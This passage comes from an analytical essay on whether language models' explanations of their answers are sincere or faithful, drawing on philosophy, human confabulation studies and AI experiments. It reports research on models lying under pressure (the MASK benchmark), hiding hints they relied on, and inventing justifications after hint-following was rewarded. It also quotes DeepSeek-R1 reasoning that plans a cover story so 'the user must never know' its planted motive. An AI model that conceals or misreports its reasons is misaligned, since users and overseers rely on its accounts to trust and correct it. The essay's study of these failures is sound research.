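Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model gets the reward. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people form true beliefs about many things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. Similarly, a model might keep track of what is true because that helps it predict text, though whether it does is an empirical question.

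To find out what a person believes, an economist might offer a dollar if one claim is true or a dollar if another is, and see which bet they take. This doesn't work on a model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can see everything inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking there, for example with a *probe*, a small separate program that tries to read from the model's internal state whether the model treats a sentence as true. They propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief:

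- *Accuracy*: the representation should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know. This isn't enough by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein retested a probe that had scored over 80% on common facts, and its accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".
- *Coherence*: related sentences should get compatible verdicts. If the model represents "The professor changed my answer" as true, it should represent "I would have chosen B without the professor" as false. Other properties are coherent too, though, such as being what most Westerners believe.
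- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the representation should work across subjects. There is some evidence against this in current models, since even positive and negated statements about cities seem to encode truth differently.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the representation when it writes. If researchers flip "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false inside the network, the model should become worse at advising someone who is about to go out in the rain.

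Each standard is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein think it wouldn't be very useful to say that a model has beliefs if nothing in it meets the standards well.

These standards are harder to apply to a model's beliefs about its own answers. To check accuracy, a researcher needs questions she can expect the model to get right, such as capital cities for geography. Counterfactual tests can show her what caused a particular answer, but she has no similar reason to expect the model to know the cause. She could train a probe on geography and apply it to statements about the model itself, but this requires great uniformity in how the model represents beliefs about the two subjects. Use may be easier to check. If the model believes that it chose B because of the professor, it should reconsider when it learns that someone misquoted him. If the researcher erases that belief, the same news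 should no longer make it reconsider.

Many philosophers don't think that belief depends on internal representations. According to *interpretationists*, a system has a belief if attributing that belief is a good way to make sense of what the system does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a standard worry that this view might imply that thermometers have beliefs. The usual reply is that attributing beliefs has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical device would. Language models may pass this test, unlike thermometers.

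Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a closely related position. He compares having a belief to being an extravert, which just means being disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways, whatever mechanism is responsible. He thinks that full belief probably involves conscious experience, so he introduces "belief\*" for the part that doesn't. Roughly, a model has a belief\* in a claim if it meets five conditions:

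- It consistently states the claim when asked.
- It often brings the claim up where it is relevant.
- It rarely denies the claim or professes ignorance.
- It draws the obvious conclusions from it.
- It keeps doing all this until it encounters evidence against the claim.

In early 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models met these conditions for common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then counted along the row and concluded in the same reply that the element was cobalt. Either answer alone would have suggested a belief\* that the model didn't have.

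Sincerity requires some fairly stable state, or pattern of behaviour, that an explanation can either match or contradict. It doesn't require settling which of these accounts is right, or whether models have minds. The choice of account does affect how to look for that state or pattern. Schwitzgebel's conditions can be checked from a model's outputs alone, while checking Herrmann and Levinstein's requires access to the network.

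### When there is no belief to report

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes standing beliefs from active judgments. A person has a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. A neural network would store such a belief in its weights, the numbers learned during training, while a judgment would be part of the activity produced by a particular input.

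A belief that the professor's remark changed this answer can't already be in the weights, because it concerns one event in one conversation. The weights could at most store a general belief, such as "I tend to defer to experts". The model has to form the specific belief during the conversation, and it may not have done so by the time the user asks, even if the remark did influence its answer.

The question might lead the model to form a judgment about the cause and report it, which would be sincere. People also form beliefs when asked, as when someone has to think about how many drawers are in their kitchen. The model might instead write a plausible explanation without forming any judgment about the cause. That explanation would be neither sincere nor insincere, because the model has no belief for it to match or contradict.

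One could object that asserting something without believing it is already insincere. Moore's sentence is absurd even though the speaker says only that she lacks the belief, not that she believes the opposite. We also blame people who confidently give directions to a street they have never heard of, but they know that they don't know the way and could have said so. Likewise, if a model believes that it doesn't know what caused its answer, "I don't know" is the sincere reply, and a confident story about maize is insincere. The objection is weaker for a model that has no view even about whether it knows.

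The best-guess definition does not cover this case, because it assumes that the agent assigns a probability to every possible answer. A researcher could look for the case by asking the same question in several ways. Chalmers suggests that if a model's verdict depends on the wording of the prompt, the model is probably making different judgments at different times and has no stable belief. The researcher would have to ask each version in a separate copy of the conversation, because any explanation the model has already written becomes part of its input, and the model may repeat it just to stay consistent.

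### Comparing a statement with a belief

To test whether a model says what it believes, researchers need a measure of the belief that doesn't depend on the statement they are testing. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, get one by asking about the same fact under different conditions. Each of their 1,500 or so examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

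1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, such as a request to write misleading publicity. Its response provides the statement, $S$.
2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they provide the belief, $B$. If they don't, the researchers record that the model has no belief.
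3. Another AI model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them. If $S \neq B$, the example counts as a lie. Evasive answers and cases of no belief do not.

The benchmark scores accuracy separately, by comparing $B$ with the truth, so whether a model is honest doesn't depend on whether its belief is true. Among the models of early 2025, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. The paper lists rates of lying for ten models, from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

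The comparison assumes that the pressure changes what the model says and not what it believes, so Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that claim to present new evidence. They also assume an intention to mislead, which they build into the scenarios but don't check. They look only for false statements, so they don't count a model as lying if it misleads with true statements or stays silent.

The most important assumption is that a model believes the answer it gives consistently when it isn't under pressure. To check this, the researchers followed GPT-4o's responses with a question meant to take it out of its role, which in effect asked whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest. This supports the method, but the replies are also only statements by the model, so they may not show what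 it believes.

Researchers would have to change this design to apply it to explanations. A researcher can ask about the poverty rate in a new conversation because the rate is the same in every conversation, but a new conversation would contain no answer about the Hohokam for the model to explain. She also can't skip the belief questions, as MASK does in one of its six categories. In that category, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the prompt supplies the facts that the model is under pressure to misreport. The archaeology prompt supplies the professor's opinion but not how that opinion affected the model's answer.

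She could instead make several copies of the conversation, each ending just after the model answers "B". In some copies she would ask neutrally, in different wordings, whether the professor's remark had changed the answer. She would also ask indirectly, for example what the model would have answered without the remark. In another copy she would add pressure, perhaps by saying that she can only use the model if it reasons independently of experts. If the model admits the influence in the neutral copies but denies it under pressure, it is probably being insincere. She can conclude this without knowing whether the remark really influenced the answer.

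If the model denies the influence in every copy, the result is much harder to interpret. The model may sincerely believe that the professor made no difference, or training may have taught it to deny such influences whenever anyone asks. In the second case, even the neutral questions would carry pressure. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a reward model, it gave higher scores to responses that left out the cue, which suggests how training could teach such denials. A stock denial would pass every consistency check in MASK, so the benchmark would record it as a belief.

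## How an explanation can have one property without the other

Suppose the professor's line did change the model's answer from Mississippian to Hohokam, and the user asks, "Why did you choose B?" The model may believe that the professor's remark changed its answer or that the maize did, and it may name either one in its reply. That makes four cases:

| Case | Cause the model believes in | Cause it states | Causally faithful? | Sincere? |
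|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | The remark | The remark | Yes | Yes |
| Lie | The remark | The maize | No | No |
| Confabulation | The maize | The maize | No | Yes |
| Trained admission | The maize | The remark | Yes | No |

*Confabulation* is giving a false account of one's reasons without knowing that it is false. It can look exactly like the lie to the user, who can't distinguish the two by rerunning the question without the professor's line. The user also can't use this test to distinguish an honest report from a trained admission.

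The trained admission would be easy to produce. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing "The professor's opinion changed my answer" whenever the prompt contains an expert's opinion and the model agrees with it. The model could learn to write this while still believing that it chose B because of the maize. When the professor's opinion did change the answer, the admission is true by luck, like the prisoner's statement in Sartre's story, but it isn't sincere. It is also true but not sincere if the model has no belief about the cause.

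*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) discusses a real experiment with a similar problem. Researchers compared a model's internal activity when it claimed to be conscious with its activity when it denied this. When they used the difference to steer the model, its claims changed accordingly. This shows that the claims depend on a disposition to make them, but it doesn't show that they depend on whatever state they are supposed to describe.

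Siegel and colleagues' Phi-CCT would detect a crude habit of admitting influence but might miss a subtler one. If the model learned to credit experts only on obscure questions, where their opinions usually do sway it, its admissions would match the real influence fairly closely, and it could score well without believing what it admitted.

The trained admission shows that a model can give faithful explanations without being sincere. Sincerity is therefore not just a weaker form of faithfulness, and neither property guarantees the other. When faithful explanations come only from a habit, the habit may match the real influence on one set of questions and stop matching it on another, and the model has no belief that would lead it to notice.

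### What sincerity needs in order to produce faithfulness

A sincere explanation will also be faithful if the model has enough *self-knowledge*, meaning true beliefs about the causes of its own behaviour, and tells the user everything relevant that it knows. To see why, let $C$ be the set of causes that matter to the reader, $B$ the set of causes the model believes in, and $S$ the set it states. Then:

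- Sincerity requires $S \subseteq B$: the model states only causes it believes in.
- Full disclosure requires $B \subseteq S$: it states all of them.
- Self-knowledge requires $B = C$: the causes it believes in are the real ones, with none missing.

The first two conditions together give $S = B$, and adding the third gives $S = C$, which is a faithful explanation. (This simple version ignores how much each cause mattered. A model that lists the right causes but exaggerates the maize would need to get the proportions right as well.)

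The lie breaks the first condition, and the confabulation breaks the third. Disclosure can also fail on its own. Suppose both the maize and the professor mattered, and the model knows this. If a user asks only whether the maize played a part, the answer "yes" is true and sincere but doesn't tell her about the professor.

An explanation that meets all three conditions is faithful, but the trained admission shows that an explanation can be faithful without meeting them all. The conditions are still useful for diagnosis, because an unfaithful explanation must have failed at least one of them. A counterfactual test can reveal that an explanation is unfaithful but not which condition failed, and the remedy depends on which one did. Rewarding a model for saying what it believes might stop it from lying, but wouldn't help if the model is confabulating, because it already says what it believes.

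### Confabulation in people

The next section considers whether models have the self-knowledge this requires. People often seem to lack it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment, disguised as a consumer survey, in which 52 people judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had made a difference.

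In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Learning the pair "ocean-moon", for example, was supposed to make them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

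When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these admissions bore little relation to the real effects. For some answers nobody admitted an influence, and for others far more people admitted one than the pairs had probably influenced, in one case more than twice as many. So asking people about a particular influence can produce false admissions as well as true ones.

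Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make such a choice, not by remembering how they made it. In a test of this idea, researchers varied five facts in a job applicant's file, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Women read the file, rated the applicant on four qualities, and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed what effect such facts would have.

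The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 for the four qualities. Both were right about what affected ratings of intelligence. The correlation with the real effects was 0.94 for the women who had read the file and 0.98 for the outsiders. For the other three qualities, the readers' answers bore little relation to the real effects (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the outsiders' answers were about as accurate.

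If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the women's reports about intelligence were both faithful and sincere but lacked *grounding*, because they didn't arise from the process they described. The women had a good theory of how people judge intelligence and correctly applied it to themselves. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Mayne and colleagues used the same reasoning when they replaced models' explanations with those of other models, and found that a model's own explanations had only a small advantage.

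These studies don't settle how often people confabulate. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some participants, including the shoppers, may have known the real cause and denied it to avoid looking foolish, which would make their denials lies. They also admit that the cue was often only one of several causes, so a student who credited her mother's detergent may have been partly right. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the data are unreliable because participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenter wanted. They also object to the comparison with outsiders, since the two groups can reach similar answers in different ways. That objection is weaker where both groups were wrong than where both were right, because participants with access to the real causes should have done better than outsiders unless something kept them from saying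 what they knew.

### Contents and causes

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about their own minds, generally including what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do. But they think people lack access to the process that connects these things. They mention an acquaintance who, when asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, said he first thought of his uncle's surname, which is the same. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

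*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) uses a similar distinction to defend introspection. It argues that critics who cite the stocking study confuse a decision process with the psychological causes of that process, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. On this view, a shopper could correctly report that she compared the knit of the stockings and came to prefer the last pair. She would be mistaken only if she claimed to know why that pair looked better.

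This distinction limits what Nisbett and Wilson's results show about introspection, but it doesn't help much with supervision. A model might correctly report that it considered the maize, and its chain of thought might be a good record of which facts it considered and in what order. But someone deciding whether to trust the answer also needs to know whether those facts would have led the model to B without the professor.

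### Choice blindness

The shoppers were explaining choices they had made, but in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to explain choices they hadn't made. According to NEJM Clinician, 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face from each pair. Six times, the experimenter handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these trials, the experimenter had used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected.

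According to a summary in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the switches went unnoticed at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* adds that their explanations for switched and genuine choices didn't differ significantly in features such as certainty, specificity and emotionality. Confabulation may therefore be hard to recognise by its wording.

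If the participants really didn't notice the switch, this is a very pure case of confabulation, since a feature of the rejected face can't be why they chose the other one. But Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that people often notice and don't say so. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between two photographs at a time on a computer, which then showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. Participants reported 56.4% of these swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick and gave them a sheet with all the pairs, they identified about 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly marked about 3% of the others.

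Ten participants reported no swaps during the experiment, but afterwards they identified about as many as everyone else did. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. Learning about the trick can't fully explain these claims, because most of the 41 participants had already mentioned the swaps when the researchers asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed special. Participants' pupils also widened more when they saw a swapped picture than when they saw one they had chosen, even if they said nothing.

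So at least some people who appear to confabulate are knowingly giving reasons they never had. This doesn't mean everyone in the 2005 experiment was doing so. Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had confirmed that the participants weren't just afraid to speak up. Sleight of hand with physical photographs may also be more convincing than a computer that shows the wrong picture eight times. Grassi and colleagues add a way to investigate the question, by looking for signs of what participants had noticed that didn't depend on their explanations.

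### Models that use hints without mentioning them

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mention the hints they use, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in false metadata. Averaged across hint types, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of its chains of thought and R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

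The experiment provides little evidence about what the models believed, although Anthropic describes them as hiding their true thought processes, which suggests lying. If they were hiding something, we would expect them to mention hints less often when the hints made them look bad. One prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. R1's rate of mentioning hints of this type was only 19%, which is consistent with hiding them, but Claude's was 41%, well above its average. These hints may also be harder to overlook than a line of metadata, so the comparison is inconclusive for both models.

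Young cites another pattern that supports either reading. On 445 logic puzzles, Cornish and Rogers found that R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model might hide helpful hints to get credit for solving the puzzles. It might also fail to register a helpful hint as a separate influence if the hint fits the rest of its reasoning.

A third possibility is that the models weren't trying to explain their answers at all. Anthropic suspected that the chains of thought that omitted hints contributed little to the answers, so it trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems to make it rely more on its chain of thought. The rate at which Claude mentioned hints rose considerably at first, but levelled off at only 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

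In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Often they invented a justification. In Anthropic's illustration, a medical question asks what increases cancer risk, a hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish. A model that exploits hints this reliably very probably registers them somewhere in the network, just as the shoppers' brains must have registered where the stockings were. But a model or a person can respond to something without believing that it caused the response.

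### Asking models about reasons planted in their reasoning

Anthropic's figures measure whether models mention a hint in their chains of thought without being asked about it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models directly to explain what they had done. They started with 50 requests for lists in which a model almost always includes a particular item, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a reason for leaving that item out into the model's chain of thought, written as though the model had thought of it. For Einstein, an "extreme" reason was that he was human and the model hated humans, while a "plausible" one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

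The team collected 45,000 lists from three models, 15,000 of them without an inserted reason. For the other 30,000, they asked a follow-up question such as "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" An AI judge counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 93.6% of 500 cases.

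| Model | Item still listed (extreme reason) | Item still listed (plausible reason) | Reason disclosed (extreme) | Reason disclosed (plausible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted reason, the item appeared more than 99% of the time, so the inserted text clearly affected the lists. The disclosure rates are less certain. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it in all 30,000 cases. If they always asked, the rates include lists that the inserted reason hadn't changed, where there was nothing to disclose. R1 could then have disclosed plausible reasons for as many as 63% of the lists that did change, but it would still have disclosed extreme reasons for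 at most about 7%.

This experiment requires much less self-knowledge than the professor example. The planted reason is written out in the model's chain of thought, and the models sometimes repeated it when asked, so they could draw on it at least some of the time. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons four times as often as extreme ones, although the researchers inserted both in the same way. It therefore seems to have concealed reasons that would reflect badly on it.

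However, Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts the same pattern. If a model explains itself by working out what reason an AI assistant would plausibly have, it will accept a concern about pseudoscience and overlook a hatred of humans. The explanation it gives in place of the hatred would be a confabulation, so the difference between the two rates can't show that the models were lying.

Two of R1's chains of thought, written in response to the follow-up question, provide more direct evidence. In one, R1 writes that it left out Einstein because it resents humanity, decides that it can't reveal this, and plans a cover story about when Einstein did his most important work. It adds that "the user must never know". If this text reflects what R1 believed, its answer was a lie by any ordinary definition. In the other, R1 writes that it left out Einstein as a deliberate provocation and plans how to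 defend the omission. Hao and colleagues see this as concealment too, but it could equally be a confabulation, because R1 never contrasts this story with a reason it takes to be the real one.

Both examples come from an unusual setup in which the instructions told R1 that its thinking was private, and the inserted text had it say that the decision was its own and not the user's. The model may simply have continued the hostile AI role that the researchers had begun writing. The transcripts show that a model can write down one reason and give the user another, but not how often this happens when nobody has suggested a secret motive.

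Hao and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity while it gave its false explanations with patterns associated with three traits. They found correlations of up to 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty, which they take as a sign that the concealment is systematic. But a polite, sincere explanation might also resemble the pattern for sycophancy. Showing that the model was lying would require the dishonesty pattern to be stronger when the model concealed the inserted reason than when it disclosed it, and the researchers don't make that comparison.

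*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) provides a closer parallel to choice blindness. Models given a false belief about what the user had asked for defended it with invented stories, such as that the user had corrected the request.

### Evidence that would distinguish lies from confabulations

One approach is to change what the model stands to lose by telling the truth, while keeping the cause of its answer the same. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) hints at what this might reveal. When models described their own behaviour, they understated how often they would do harmful things, but most of this understatement disappeared when the question was about AI assistants in general. The models may have known about the behaviour and been reluctant to admit it, or they may have sincerely believed that they behave better than average, as people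 can.

Hao and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to make this comparison sharper. Researchers could show a model its own conversation about Einstein, including the inserted reason, and tell it that another assistant wrote it. If the model still couldn't identify the reason for the omission, it would probably be misreading the text, and its original explanation could be sincere. If it attributed the omission to hatred of humans in "another assistant's" conversation but denied this in its own, misreading would no longer be a good explanation for the denial. The model could still be sincerely mistaken about itself, so the researchers would also need to check whether it used the information in other ways. They could ask it to predict whether Einstein would return to the list if someone deleted the inserted sentence. A model that correctly predicts that he would, while telling the user that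 the sentence didn't affect the omission, is very likely lying.

Researchers can test the same prediction for the professor's remark, where the model can't identify the cause by reading its own reasoning. A wrong prediction would be evidence of confabulation if the model had no reason to get it wrong on purpose. A correct prediction is harder to interpret, because the model could have guessed it from what it knows about experts' influence in general. Even a guess would be a belief about the cause, though, so denying it would be insincere whether or not the belief is grounded.

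If a model has learned to give the same denial to every question, evidence from inside the network could help, but finding a state that affects the explanation isn't enough. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a tool that translates a model's internal state into English and back again. In one experiment, researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the English description "even numbers are rewarded" and used the difference to alter the model's state, and the model's choices changed. The tool's developers took this as evidence that the tool had revealed a belief. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state could instead represent the task's instructions or a tendency to produce certain outputs, since either would respond to the change in the same way.

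To say that the model that chose B lied, researchers would need to find a state in it that functions like a belief in several ways. The state should be present when the professor's remark changed the answer and absent when the same remark made no difference. Altering it should change both the model's explanation and its prediction of what it would have answered without the remark. If the state is present while the model writes that the maize convinced it, the explanation is a lie. If altering the state changes only whether the model writes "The professor's opinion changed my answer", the researchers have probably found a trained admission rather than a belief.

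## Whether models know their own reasons

Suppose the professor's remark changes a model's answer to 20 questions out of 100, and after each answer a user asks whether the remark made a difference. If the model knows only that such remarks usually don't matter, it will sincerely say "no" every time. It will be right 80 times, but the user can't tell from its replies which answers the remark changed, because they are all the same.

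Without self-knowledge, an honest model can only guess about itself. The guess may be good, like the explanations that the women in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment gave for their ratings of the job applicant's intelligence. But a user could get an equally good guess from another model or from her own common sense. A sincere explanation is worth more than that only if the model knows something about itself that outsiders don't.

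### Predicting one's own answers

The standard test for such privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. It compares two models:

1. Researchers record how the first model behaves on many prompts.
2. They train the first model to answer questions about its own behaviour, using these records. They train a second model to answer the same questions about the first, using the same records.
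3. Both models predict how the first will behave on new prompts.

If the first model predicts better, it must be using something that the records don't contain. The models had to predict without writing a chain of thought. In one question, they had to predict the second letter of the first model's reply to a request to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would reply "Togo", the correct prediction is "o".

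Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time after training on the same facts about Llama, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35% however many examples it got. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, at 49.4% to 36.6%, so one model being the better predictor overall can't explain both results.

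Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model would work out internally that it would say "Togo", then read off the "o". This would explain why the models failed at questions about longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. A model can simulate itself in this way without knowing anything about why it would say "Togo".

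The team also ran a test closer to the professor example, asking the models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama. Llama predicted its own responses with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But it no longer had an advantage over GPT-4o, which learned to predict Llama's responses with 76.5% accuracy.

Outperforming one rival may also be too easy a test. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) require a model's self-reports to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Some apparent successes don't meet this standard. For example, Barez and colleagues cite a finding that models are no better at estimating their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, than at estimating other models'.

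### Reporting preferences that training instilled

In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues asked models about the considerations behind their choices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical about introspection in general, but their paper *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes this as the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person was shopping for a different product, such as a condo or a refrigerator, and had random weights for five of its attributes. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights.

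The researchers asked the two models how heavily they weighed each attribute, and the models' reports correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and the original models' guesses correlated with them at only 0.10 and −0.01. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because the researchers asked in separate conversations. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for products that the examples didn't cover. It also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

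An outsider could still estimate the weights from many of the model's choices, which is how the researchers measured them, but the model can report them without making any choices.

This doesn't show where the reports come from. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that training a model to take risks might separately teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking". The model would then describe itself correctly, but if it stopped taking risks, it would still say that it did. They call this *causal bypassing*, because the state the report describes doesn't cause the report. Similarly, a hint might change a model's answer and independently prompt the model to mention the hint.

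Morris and Plunkett expect grounded reports, which arise from the state they describe, to be more reliable in unfamiliar situations, because training can't store a correct self-description for every situation in advance. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They found that ordinary training on self-reports led to bypassing. When they altered the model's internal values and trained it to report the altered ones, its reports became more accurate, particularly on data unlike the training data.

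### Explaining internal computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether a model can also learn to describe what happens inside it. They used standard interpretability experiments to produce the correct answers, then trained models to predict the results. In one task, the researchers replaced part of Qwen3-8B's internal state while it completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", and the explainer had to say whether and how the output would change. In another, the explainer saw a multiple-choice question containing a line such as "Hint: B" and had to say what Qwen would answer without that line. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right:

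| Question about Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if part of its internal state is replaced? | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| What happens if the hint is removed? | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The trained Qwen explained itself better than Llama explained it on both tasks. The untrained Qwen did badly, predicting a change only 8.6% of the time even though the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint changed about half of its answers. So without special training, its denials that a hint mattered were almost no evidence that the hint didn't matter, even if they were sincere.

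In a third task, models described *features*, patterns in a model's internal state that become active for particular kinds of text, such as names of cities. The researchers inserted a feature from Llama-3.1-8B directly into the explainer's input and asked what kind of text activated the feature. Another AI model compared the descriptions with reference labels and scored them out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 for its own features, but two closely related models did about as well, with 77.0 and 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a converter between the two Llama models' internal states.

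These scores suggest that the advantage comes from having similar internal states rather than from being the same model. Li and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and Singh and colleagues base an objection on it. They argue that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while any other model first has to learn to translate them. On this view, the result does not show introspection.

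The objection seems right about features but less convincing about hints. In the hint task, both explainers read only text, so neither had internal states to translate. A likelier explanation is that Qwen can simulate itself. It can work out its own answer without the hint to find out whether the hint matters, whereas Llama has to predict Qwen's mistakes. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation counts as privileged access.

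They deny that it is introspection in the strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own states *as* its own states. Judging the mood of a film review also uses a model's internal states, and nobody calls that introspection. The distinction matters for theories of the mind, but a supervisor doesn't need the model to introspect in the strong sense. If the model can reliably find out by simulation that it would have chosen Mississippian without the professor's remark, she can use what it tells her.

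### Telling a grounded report from an accurate one

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, returned to the question of whether reports about instilled preferences are grounded. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. A character scores each option $x$ by adding up its five attributes:

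$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \cdot \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of attribute $i$, the fraction rescales that value to run from 0 to 1 over the range the researchers allow, and $p_i$ is the character's hidden weight for the attribute. Suppose Samsa weights noise at −100 and price at −40, and is choosing between two machines that differ only in noise and price. If one is as loud and cheap as possible and the other as quiet and expensive as possible, these two attributes add −100 to the first machine's score and −40 to the second's, so he buys the quiet one.

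The team compared three sets of weights for each character: the ones they had assigned, the ones they could infer from the model's choices, and the ones the model reported when asked. The correlation between the first two, *decision performance*, shows whether the model learned to choose as intended. The correlation between the last two, which they call *faithfulness*, shows whether the model describes its choices accurately.

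After 1,000 training steps, decision performance was 0.82 but faithfulness was only about 0.25. The model had learned to choose as Samsa would but not to say what he cared about. By step 3,000, decision performance had risen slightly to 0.92, and faithfulness had risen to 0.83. The researchers never trained the model to report on itself. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well, but their reports about the new preferences weren't accurate. Two of them had negative faithfulness, which the team can't fully explain.

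To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the effects of training from one group of layers after another. This affected the later version of the model 5 or 6 layers earlier than the first, so its preferences seemed to have moved to earlier layers. The researchers suspect that the model already has machinery for putting information into words, and that this machinery can use only information available early enough. An experiment on the 14B model supports this. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate than when they trained all 40. Training only later layers didn't have this benefit.

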